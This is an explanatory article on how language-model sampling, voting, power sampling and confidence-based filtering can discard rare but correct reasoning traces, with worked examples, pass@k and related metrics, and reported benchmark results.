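# Do language models discard unusual correct reasoning? Self-guided search, self-training and automated research

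## How a model searches among its own solutions, and how losses are measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Given a hard question, current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often have a model write many solutions to the same question and then keep one. When nobody knows the correct answer, the rule for choosing a solution usually relies on the probability the model assigns to it, how often the model's attempts agree, or how highly the model rates the work when asked. Choosing this way favours what the model does most often. It can therefore discard reasoning that is correct but rare for the model, along with the much larger amount of rare reasoning that is wrong. The problem is most serious when AI systems do research, because the correct answers are not yet known.

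A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students, asks how many triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) satisfy a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000. Together, these conditions imply that (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100, and counting the possibilities gives 601. A solver who finds only the symmetric triple (100, 100, 100) answers 1. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. Only one solution gave 601, while 124 gave 1, so a majority vote returned 1 and discarded the correct solution.

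### Traces, likelihood and temperature

A trace is one complete line of reasoning, from question to answer. The model builds it from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and the sampling program draws one. The trace's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the drawn tokens. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) write this in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* as p(τ) = ∏ p(τₜ | τ₍<ₜ₎), where τ is the trace and τₜ is its token number t. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a likelihood of about 5 × 10⁻²³. Since every long trace has a very low likelihood, calling one "unlikely" is only meaningful in comparison with other traces for the same question.

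Because the draws are random, a second run can differ from the first. Temperature controls how far the draws stray from the model's most probable tokens. The program raises each token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the model gives 0.9 to one continuation and 0.1 to another, the split becomes roughly 0.99 to 0.01 at temperature 0.5, and 0.75 to 0.25 at temperature 2. A low temperature thus mostly removes uncommon continuations before anything has evaluated where they lead. That helps when the model gets one attempt and hurts when it gets many. For one mid-sized code model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt per problem and 0.8 with a hundred.

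Confidence is a broader term than likelihood and covers any score of certainty computed from the model itself, such as the average token probability or the model's stated probability of being right. The choice of score matters because likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, so it penalises long solutions for every extra token. Chen and colleagues found that picking one program out of many by its average log-probability did better than picking at random, while picking by the summed log-probability, which is the logarithm of the likelihood, could do slightly worse.

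### Where a correct trace can go missing

A correct trace can be lost at three points. It may not appear among the samples drawn from the model, the selection rule may not select it, or training may make it rarer, so that later samples no longer contain it.

Whether a correct answer is lost because the model never writes it or because it isn't selected depends heavily on the number of samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition questions to three open reasoning models and took a majority vote over 16 responses per question. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 responses in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the other 57%, no selection rule could have found it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small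 open model from Meta, attempt 128 problems from the MATH benchmark up to 10,000 times each. The model had reached a correct answer on 82.9% of the problems after 100 samples and on 98.4% after 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any selection rule based on voting or a reward model (a network trained to score answers) was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so selection lost nearly everything the extra samples had added. A claim that a model never wrote a correct answer therefore applies only to a given number of samples, since any trace with a non-zero probability would eventually appear.

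Majority voting is one kind of self-guided search, which keeps or drops candidates based on the model's own likelihood, confidence, agreement or judgement, with no outside check.

A verifier checks the model's solutions from outside. For a contest problem, it compares the final number with the answer key. For a program, it runs a suite of tests, and for a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker goes through every step. A matching number confirms the answer but not the reasoning, and tests cover only the inputs they include, while the proof checker covers the whole argument. None of these checks depends on how probable the trace was, so a solution that the model writes once in 200 attempts passes as easily as a common one.

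Training also uses verifiers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, the model attempts a question and receives a fixed reward if the verifier passes the attempt, or nothing if it fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make passing solutions more likely and failing ones less likely (*ReSyn*, 2026). The objective in *Tulu 3* also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. A correct trace that the model did not sample during training gets no reward and can lose probability to rewarded traces, even though no verifier has rejected it.

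### Four meanings of "unusual"

Reasoning can be unusual in several ways, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. A reasoning trace may have low likelihood, meaning the model seldom writes it. It may end in a minority answer, one that few of the samples reach. It may be unfamiliar to a judge, the model that scores it, which need not be the model that wrote it. Or it may contain an idea that nobody in the field has proposed before.

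Unlikely traces can still produce the majority answer. Suppose three traces, each with a probability of 0.15, reach the correct answer by different routes, while a single trace with a probability of 0.30 reaches a wrong one. The wrong trace is the likeliest of the four, yet the correct answer gets 45% of the votes against 30%. Yang and colleagues use an example like this to explain how a method that favours individually likely traces can overturn a correct vote. Voting, in turn, may well lose a rare route even when it keeps the answer that route reached. This doesn't matter on a contest problem, but it does if the route was a shorter proof or a method that would have carried over to other problems. Accuracy figures don't measure that loss.

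A judge can still rate a minority answer highly. In the AIME case, Zhao and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate its own solutions for correctness. The only solution ending in 601, the right answer, scored 0.98, while the solutions ending in 1 averaged at most 0.36. The model's ratings therefore identified the right answer, which choosing its most common answer would have missed.

Model judges do respond to familiarity, though. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared the verdicts of language models with those of people and found that nearly all the models favoured text of low perplexity, meaning text whose tokens the judging model would have predicted well, whether or not the judge had written it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge gave full marks for originality to every story that a language model had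 written, which differed greatly from human readers' ratings. These studies tested chat replies and stories rather than mathematics, and neither shows that a judge would reject a correct proof because its style was strange, but they give a reason to test for it.

Rarity for a model is even less closely related to novelty in a field. A model may almost never produce an argument found in every textbook, yet it can readily write a conjecture that no one has published. Experiments on contest problems, which have known answers, measure what is rare for a model, so conclusions about discovery need separate evidence.

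### Why likely reasoning is usually the better bet

Most rare traces are wrong. Seven answers to the AIME problem each appeared exactly once in the 200 solutions, and six were wrong (2, 100, 301, 303, 45151 and 45451). A rule that protected every answer that appeared only once would also have protected these six errors.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, sampled solutions to MATH problems from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and found that the correct ones had noticeably higher likelihoods than the incorrect ones. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a version of the code model Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability out of 100 raised this to 44.5%, and choosing with unit tests raised it to 77.5%. Selecting by log-probability therefore gained about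 seven percentage points over a single sample, but it missed correct solutions that the samples contained for another 33% of the problems.

Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for the general process of moving probability toward outputs a model already favours. Sampling at a low temperature does this roughly, one token at a time, as the model writes. Training a model on its own highest-scoring outputs makes the change permanent. Sharpening adds no information to the model, but it makes existing knowledge easier to extract as long as the model's certainty tracks correctness. On the AIME problem, the model's favourite answer was wrong, so sharpening would have made the correct answer, 601, even rarer.

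### Counting successes with pass@k

Researchers who want to know what a model can reach, apart from what a selection rule would pick, use pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem, with n no smaller than k, and counting the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain no correct one, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one. A benchmark score averages this share over the problems. For the AIME problem, n is 200 and c is 1, which makes pass@1 0.5% and pass@64 exactly 64/200, or 32%. The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. Computing 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ from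 the observed success rate p = 1/200 is simpler, but it gives a biased estimate, in this case 27%.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts. Imagine that model A has a 0.1 chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. A has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%, while B scores 60% at both, and A overtakes B at the ninth attempt. A is clearly more useful with 64 attempts and a verifier, but B is more useful with one attempt. If only a vote chooses among the 64 attempts, the comparison depends on A's mistakes. The correct answer may win with even a tenth of the samples if the wrong answers vary widely, but the vote fails if they concentrate on one wrong answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as within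 a model's scope if any of k samples solves it, and the dispute over whether RLVR narrows that scope concerns curves that cross in this way.

Pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. If a problem has 30 possible answers, a program that guesses at random has a pass@64 of about 89%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 values. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 samples. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts succeed. Model A scores 100% on it up to τ = 0.1 and zero beyond, and model B scores 60% at every threshold above zero. Cover@τ filters out lucky guesses, but it filters out rare correct reasoning just as thoroughly, since the solution ending in 601 would fail any threshold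 above 0.005.

Brown and colleagues instead read the reasoning. They graded by hand 105 traces that had reached the accepted answer on grade-school word problems, and found over 90% of them sound. Among problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 traces were sound, one was faulty, and the other three belonged to a problem whose answer key was wrong. The sample is small, and the problems are easy ones with open-ended numerical answers that are hard to guess, but the result suggests that even when a model rarely solves a problem, its correct answers often come from sound reasoning.

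Grading reasoning by hand does not scale, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses CoT-Pass@k. This metric keeps the same formula, but c counts only attempts with both a correct answer and correct reasoning, and a language model judges the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer alone. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. CoT-Pass@k therefore currently offers little protection against counting correct answers with faulty reasoning.

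Verifier errors can also lower the score by rejecting correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. At least one such solution failed for 35 of 122 problems. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs but the tests accept only one, so an outside check can also reject correct work for being different.

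For independent samples, pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct attempt, so even with a perfect verifier it doesn't show whether that probability belongs to one solution or is spread over twenty. Solution coverage is the share of all distinct correct solutions to a problem that appear in a set of samples. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, a player must combine given numbers, using each once, to hit a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, both 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 and 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 work. A model that writes the first every time has a perfect pass@k, even though it never produces the second. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) report that RLVR on Countdown cut solution coverage by up to 67% while pass@1 rose. They could measure coverage because an exact solver lists every valid expression, with mere reorderings counted once. Ordinary mathematics problems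 have no such list, so for those Zhou and Li use proxies, such as the number of different sequences of calculations in the traces, which cannot reveal a correct route that no sample took.

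## Search guided by likelihood

The most direct way to search with a model's own probabilities is to look for the trace with the highest likelihood. No program can check every trace, because the number of possibilities multiplies with each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which takes little compute but can miss the most likely trace. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening X has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single trace. Opening Y has a probability of 0.6 but then splits evenly among three traces, each with a likelihood of 0.2. Greedy decoding chooses Y and ends with a trace half as likely as the one that begins with X.

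### Beam search and best-first search

Beam search extends several partial traces in parallel. At each step, the program extends every partial trace with the model's most probable next tokens, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps the m traces with the highest totals, where m is the beam width. With a width of two, the search keeps both openings after the first step and finds the trace behind X. It can still drop a correct trace that has one improbable early step, even if the model would have assigned high probability to every later step.

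Best-first search postpones unlikely openings instead of deleting them. It keeps partial traces in a queue and always extends the most likely one. In the example, it extends Y first, finds three continuations with a likelihood of 0.2 each, and returns to X, which has a likelihood of 0.4. Adding tokens never raises a trace's likelihood, so the first complete trace to reach the front of the queue is the most likely complete trace. However, the queue grows very large on long solutions, and limiting its size removes this guarantee.

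Beam search may return several traces that all use the same idea. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried beam search with a width of four on 100 MATH problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of the four returned traces was right. With a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, beam search solved 82 problems, while one random sample per problem solved 81. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 84 and 82. The four traces solved so few more problems than a single sample that they were probably close copies of each other.

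The results also depend on which probability the search uses to rank branches. Huang, Xia and colleagues built a similar tree search that stops once the end-of-thinking marker is among the eight most probable next tokens. They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 MATH problems, where random sampling was right 84% of the time and used 3,419 tokens per answer. Ranking branches by the probability of the newest token alone shortened answers to 2,129 tokens but lowered accuracy to 79%. Ranking them by the average log-probability of the whole trace so far shortened answers to 2,609 tokens and raised accuracy to 92%.

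Much of the loss came from stopping too early. Accuracy under the newest-token rule recovered to 89% when the search accepted the end marker only if it ranked in the top half of the eight candidates. A five-point drop is only five of the 100 problems, but widening the search lowered accuracy under the newest-token rule and raised it under the whole-trace rule. Here, confidence in the whole line of reasoning was a useful guide, unlike confidence in the latest token.

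### Power sampling

Power sampling still draws traces at random, but from a distribution that favours likely traces more strongly than the model does:

q(τ) = p(τ)^α / Z

Here p(τ) is the likelihood of trace τ, α is an exponent greater than 1, and Z is the sum of p(τ)^α over all traces. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. If one trace is twice as likely as another, an exponent of 4 makes it sixteen times as likely. As α grows, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely trace.

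Sampling at a temperature of 1/α differs from power sampling because it raises each token's probability to the power α separately. In the example with openings X and Y, take α = 2. Low temperature compares 0.4² = 0.16 for X with 0.6² = 0.36 for Y, so the most likely trace, which starts with X, falls from 40% to 31%. Power sampling squares the probabilities of complete traces before adding them. X gets 0.4² = 0.16 and Y gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which raises X to 57%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that power sampling takes the future of each step into account. An improbable step can survive if the model gives high probability to what follows it, but a trace that is improbable as a whole becomes even rarer.

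No program can compute Z for real traces, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two traces' likelihoods. The program writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds that favour more likely text and correct for how readily the rewriting step produces each version. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block.

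The results strongly support this kind of search. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, solved with one final answer per problem. The last row gives results for the same model after reinforcement learning on MATH problems with GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

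| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling used no training or answer key, yet it came within four points of the trained model on mathematics and beat it on programming. On MATH500, its pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) was higher than the trained model's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

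Two details make these results less impressive. Lowering the temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500. The largest reported lead over reinforcement learning, 73.2% against 13.4% on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, owes much to the fact that training on mathematics had lowered the model's programming score from its original 21.3%.

### Whether the power distribution is the right target

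The algorithm reaches the power distribution only if it runs long enough, and random rewriting is slow to change a solution's approach. If the choice between two proof strategies falls at token 20 of a 1,000-token trace, only 2% of random cuts are early enough to change it. The rest rewrite details within the same strategy. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. To check that these points mark real decisions, they rewrote solutions 16 times from each of several positions. On average, 63% of the final answers were distinct after cuts at the largest rises in uncertainty, compared with 47% after cuts at the smallest.

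Choosing the cuts this way raised accuracy on MATH500 by 0.1 to 5.9 points over random cuts for all five models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most, rising from 73.1% to 79.0%. The model therefore assigned enough probability to some correct solutions that the original sampler missed, but the sampler rarely went back far enough to find them.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that these samplers come near the power distribution. They examined Power-SMC, a faster variant that generates many partial traces in parallel, weights them by likelihood, and occasionally replaces low-weight traces with copies of high-weight ones. They started with 64 partial traces, and within 64 tokens about eight of them had nearly all the weight. By the end of generation, all the traces descended from six distinct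 beginnings. Approaches that began differently had been lost, whether or not they were correct.

A much cruder rule did almost as well on mathematics. Talwar and colleagues wrote 16 traces in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this scored 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature. On GPQA Diamond, the rule scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC. However, writing several complete traces and picking the one with the highest average log-probability did slightly better there than Power-SMC for all three models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting likely text, which doesn't require sampling accurately from q.

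Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by training models to reproduce it. They used the original model's log-likelihood as the reward and added a penalty for drifting away from that model, weighted so that the optimal result of training is exactly the power distribution. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, this gave the best scores of any method, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond. With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored 43.6% on MATH500, below Power-SMC's 46.6%. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, training collapsed into very short answers.

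The collapse happens because likelihood penalizes length. A two-line answer can easily be more likely than a careful proof, and an exponent of 4 magnifies the difference. Search methods that don't fully reach the power distribution happen to avoid its worst consequence.

However, Zhou and colleagues' sampler usually outperformed generating many complete traces and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability, given the same token budget. It scored higher in all six comparisons when those traces came from ordinary sampling, and in five of six when they came from low-temperature sampling. So revising a trace at well-chosen points can do better than selecting among finished ones. The comparison doesn't show that a closer match to the power distribution caused the gain, and the collapse into short answers is a reason to doubt it. More likely, revising at decision points is an efficient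 way to find traces that are both probable and complete.

Weak sharpening may even make rare correct solutions easier to sample. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward an exponent of 1.5, pass@k on MATH500 rose above the untrained model's at large k, while higher exponents lowered it. A model's rare traces include many kinds of error, and removing some of those errors leaves more probability for rare correct traces.

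### More correct traces, but a wrong vote

Power sampling can also make correct traces more common but the final answer worse. Suppose a model can write three correct traces with a probability of 0.12 each, one wrong trace with 0.20, and 44 other wrong traces with 0.01 each, and each wrong trace ends in a different answer. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.36 and the most likely wrong answer has 0.20, so a vote over enough samples picks the correct one.

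At α = 3, each correct trace gets a weight of 0.12³ = 0.001728, and the three together get 0.005184. The leading wrong trace gets 0.20³ = 0.008, and the 44 others together get 0.000044. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.013228 gives the probabilities in the table, which also lists probabilities for other exponents.

| α | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | All other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
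| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.0002 |

When α increases from 1 to 3, the chance that a single trace is correct rises from 36% to 39%, and pass@8 rises from 97.2% to 98.1%. But the leading wrong answer now has 60% of the probability and wins the vote. Sharpening nearly eliminates the 44 scattered errors, but most of their probability goes to the one wrong trace that was more likely than any correct trace.

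Yang and colleagues call this failure "coverage mismatch", because power sampling favours single traces while a vote adds them up. They looked for it in three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, drawing eight traces per problem in programming, competition mathematics and physics. They compared an equal vote among the traces with a vote weighted to imitate the power distribution at α = 4. Programs have no single final answer to count, so for these they replaced the vote with a measure of similarity between programs.

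The weighted version did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest fall was 18.5 percentage points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, on competition mathematics with NVIDIA's Nemotron model. Taking the first trace without a vote would have scored 21.5% there. In a setting that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the average probability on correct traces rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over its strongest rival fell from +0.132 to −0.072.

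A fixed exponent also affects some problems far more than others, which Yang and colleagues call "dose mismatch". If two traces' log-likelihoods differ by 1, raising α from 1 to 4 multiplies the ratio of their weights by e³, or about 20. If they differ by 10, the factor is e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Talwar and colleagues report that differences of tens are common even between rewritten blocks of one trace. On many problems, the weighted vote therefore probably did little more than pick the most likely of the eight traces.

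The experiment provides only limited evidence about power sampling in use, because reweighting eight ordinary traces differs from drawing eight new ones from the sharpened distribution. Yang and colleagues compared a weighted vote with repeated power sampling on 1,118 question-answering problems, and the two gave the same answer 99.55% of the time. But their weighted traces came from a power sampler, so the comparison doesn't test reweighting ordinary traces.

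Their repair addresses both mismatches. It ranks the eight traces by likelihood and uses only the rank, so the size of the gaps in likelihood no longer matters. The extra weight rises with rank but levels off before the top, so the most likely trace gets no more weight than the next few. With the published parameter values, no trace's vote counts for more than about twice any other's. Compared with an equal vote, the repaired version did better in five settings, tied in one and did slightly worse in three, with changes between −1.0 and +1.5 points. It removed the large losses mostly by staying close to an equal vote, which also kept its gains small.

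### Choosing how far to sharpen

The table for the worked example also shows the correct answer's probability rising and then falling as α increases. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive the rule behind this. Let P be the probability that a trace drawn at exponent α is correct. Then

dP/dα = P(1 − P)(μ_C − μ_I)

where μ_C is the average log-likelihood of the correct traces and μ_I that of the incorrect ones, both under the sharpened distribution. Sharpening further helps a problem only while correct traces are likelier on average than wrong ones. In the example this holds at first, because the 44 rare errors drag down the average for wrong traces. As sharpening removes them, the average approaches the likelihood of the one wrong trace at 0.20, which is above 0.12. The correct answer's probability peaks at about 0.50 near α = 1.8, and the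 wrong answer takes the lead near α = 2.15.

Real problems differ in the same way. On 20 MATH500 problems, Xiao and colleagues compared five exponents from 1 to 16. One problem reached its best accuracy only at 16, while another already had perfect accuracy at 2. Average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower when using 2 for every problem than when using the best exponent for each, and 17 points lower when using 4.

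Choosing the exponent by the formula would require knowing which traces are correct. Xiao and colleagues use agreement between answers instead. Their method raises α if traces whose answers agree with many others tend to be likelier, and lowers it if they tend to be less likely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 81.4% on MATH500, against 74.8% for power sampling at α = 4. Part of the gain may come from the majority vote that the method takes over its samples at the end.

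Agreement also fails as a substitute when the model makes the same mistake often. In the worked example, the average relationship between agreement and likelihood stays positive at α = 1, 2 and 3. The method would tend to keep sharpening even after the wrong answer had overtaken the correct one, because the wrong answer would then be both the most likely and the most common.

### One step, many wordings

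A model assigns likelihoods to strings of tokens, and the same reasoning step can usually be written as many different strings. Suppose a model gives 60% to one proof step, spread evenly over ten wordings, and 10% to another step that has only one wording. Each wording of the favoured step has a likelihood of 6%, so a search that ranks strings puts the other step first. Power sampling adds up the likelihoods of a step's wordings, but only after raising each to the power α. Splitting a step evenly over n wordings therefore divides its weight by n^(α−1), which is 1,000 for ten wordings at α = 4. The favoured step's advantage shrinks from 6:1 to about 1.3:1.

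The company Harmonic designed its theorem prover, described in *Aristotle* (2025), to avoid this penalty. The prover searches for proofs in the formal language Lean by having a model propose fragments of code, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Ranking the fragments by log-probability would penalise any step that can be written in several equivalent ways. Aristotle instead samples proposals and estimates how promising each step is from how often it comes up. It treats two proposals as the same step if they lead to equivalent proof states, so different wordings of one step are counted together.

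Lean makes this merging possible because the program can run each fragment and compare the results. For reasoning in ordinary language, someone or something has to judge whether two passages make the same point. The lack of an automatic test may well do the most harm to arguments with no standard phrasing, because their probability is spread over many wordings, while a stock argument's is concentrated in a few.

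Counting samples doesn't help with a step that the model almost never proposes. Aristotle adds an exploration bonus to the estimated value of each step it has sampled, so the search also tries steps other than the one it currently rates highest. A wrong step only wastes computing time, because Lean checks the finished proof. The full system, which also plans in ordinary language and has a separate geometry solver, produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

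## Voting and filtering by confidence

When questions have short answers, a majority vote can group traces by their final answers alone, which is cruder than Aristotle's merging of equivalent proof steps. A program samples many traces at a moderate temperature, reads the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 56.5% under greedy decoding.

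A trace's chance of appearing in the sample is its likelihood, so an answer's share of the votes estimates a sum:

P(a) = Σ p(τ), over all traces τ that end in answer a

Wang, Wei and colleagues expected adding up traces in this way to favour correct answers, because sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes lead to many different answers.

Weighting each vote by the likelihood of its trace lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Likely traces already appear more often, so this weighting counts likelihood twice, much as power sampling does with an exponent of 2. Adjusting the weights for length brought accuracy back to 74.1%, almost the same as the plain vote, because PaLM gave nearly equal length-adjusted probabilities to all its traces, right or wrong.

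### When more samples make the vote worse

With enough samples, the vote shares approach P(a), so the vote returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are easy, with a 90% chance that a single trace is correct, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. Suppose also that all the wrong traces for a question give the same answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that a vote gets right.

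| Samples per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 40.7 | 69.9 |
| 25 | 100.0 | 30.6 | 65.3 |
| No limit | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

As more samples are added, overall accuracy first rises because voting quickly corrects occasional errors on easy questions. It then falls because the most common answer to a hard question is wrong, and more samples make that answer more likely to win. A single trace has a fair chance of answering a hard question correctly, but the chance that the vote does so falls toward zero as the number of samples grows.

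On real benchmarks, accuracy often stops improving as the number of samples grows. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, found that for models from three families, voting over 56 samples did no better on GSM8K than voting over 24.

### How DeepConf filters traces

Large votes are also expensive. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that voting raised Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME, at a cost of 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens. Their method, DeepConf, uses the model's confidence to decide which traces deserve a vote. It starts with a score for each token position t:

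C_t = −(1/k) Σ log P_t(j), over the k most probable tokens j

A high score means the model puts most of its probability on one next token. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a score of 1.97, while an even split gives 0.69. The first score is higher because the logarithm of 0.02 is strongly negative. Studies of DeepConf usually set k to 20.

Unlike likelihood, this score doesn't depend on which token the program samples, so choosing an improbable token doesn't directly lower a trace's score. The score falls only if the model's predictions for the tokens that follow are uncertain. In principle, DeepConf could therefore keep a rare line of reasoning if the model predicts its later steps with high confidence.

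DeepConf then averages the token scores over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, and reduces the averages to one score per trace. One version takes the lowest window average, another takes the mean of the lowest tenth, and a third, called tail confidence, uses only the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf keeps the top 10% or the top 90% of traces by this score. Each remaining trace counts as a vote for its answer, with a weight equal to its confidence.

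DeepConf can also save tokens by stopping low-confidence traces early. It first writes 16 complete traces and scores each by its lowest-confidence window. In the strict setting, it sets a threshold at the score that only the best 10% of these traces reach. It stops any later trace whose current window falls below the threshold, and that trace gets no vote. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote or DeepConf has started 512 traces. Across four mathematics contests and three models, the strict setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a full vote.

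Filtering after all 512 traces had finished produced some large gains. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), keeping the top tenth of traces by tail confidence raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% under a plain vote to 83.9%. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the same filter raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 97.0% to 99.9% but lowered it on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such drops to overconfidence in wrong answers. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the four-point drop on HMMT is little more than one problem.

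Weighting the votes by average confidence without filtering changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. DeepConf's gains therefore came mainly from removing traces.

### What confidence adds to a vote

The best case for confidence comes from how it changes during a trace. In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that confidence tends to rise from the beginning to the end of a correct trace, while in wrong traces it rises less or falls. Their method gives each trace a score

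s = C̄ + β ΔC

where C̄ is the trace's average confidence, ΔC is the average over its last tenth minus the average over its first tenth, and β sets how much the change counts. An answer's total is the average score of its traces times the square root of their number. The square root weakens the majority's advantage. An answer with 100 votes gets a factor of 10 and one with 25 votes gets a factor of 5, so the smaller group wins if its average score is more than twice as high.

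With 512 traces per question, this rule averaged 74.6% accuracy across four models and four contests, compared with 69.2% for a plain vote and 72.9% for DeepConf with tail confidence. It produced 26 more correct answers out of 480 than the plain vote and did at least as well in all 16 combinations of model and contest. Confidence can therefore identify some correct minority answers.

The best β differs between models, though, so the rule needs outside data to set it. Wang, Liu and colleagues estimated β from questions with known answers. They left out Qwen3 because, they say, its training controls the spread of its token probabilities and so disrupts the pattern.

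Filters have helped much less in other tests. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, drew 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested DeepConf's filters on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. Keeping the most confident 90% of traces changed the result by at most one question per benchmark. Keeping the top 10% lowered accuracy on all three. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 81.7% to about 74%. Liu and colleagues point out that keeping a tenth of 128 traces leaves only about 13 for the vote, compared with 51 when Fu and colleagues filtered 512.

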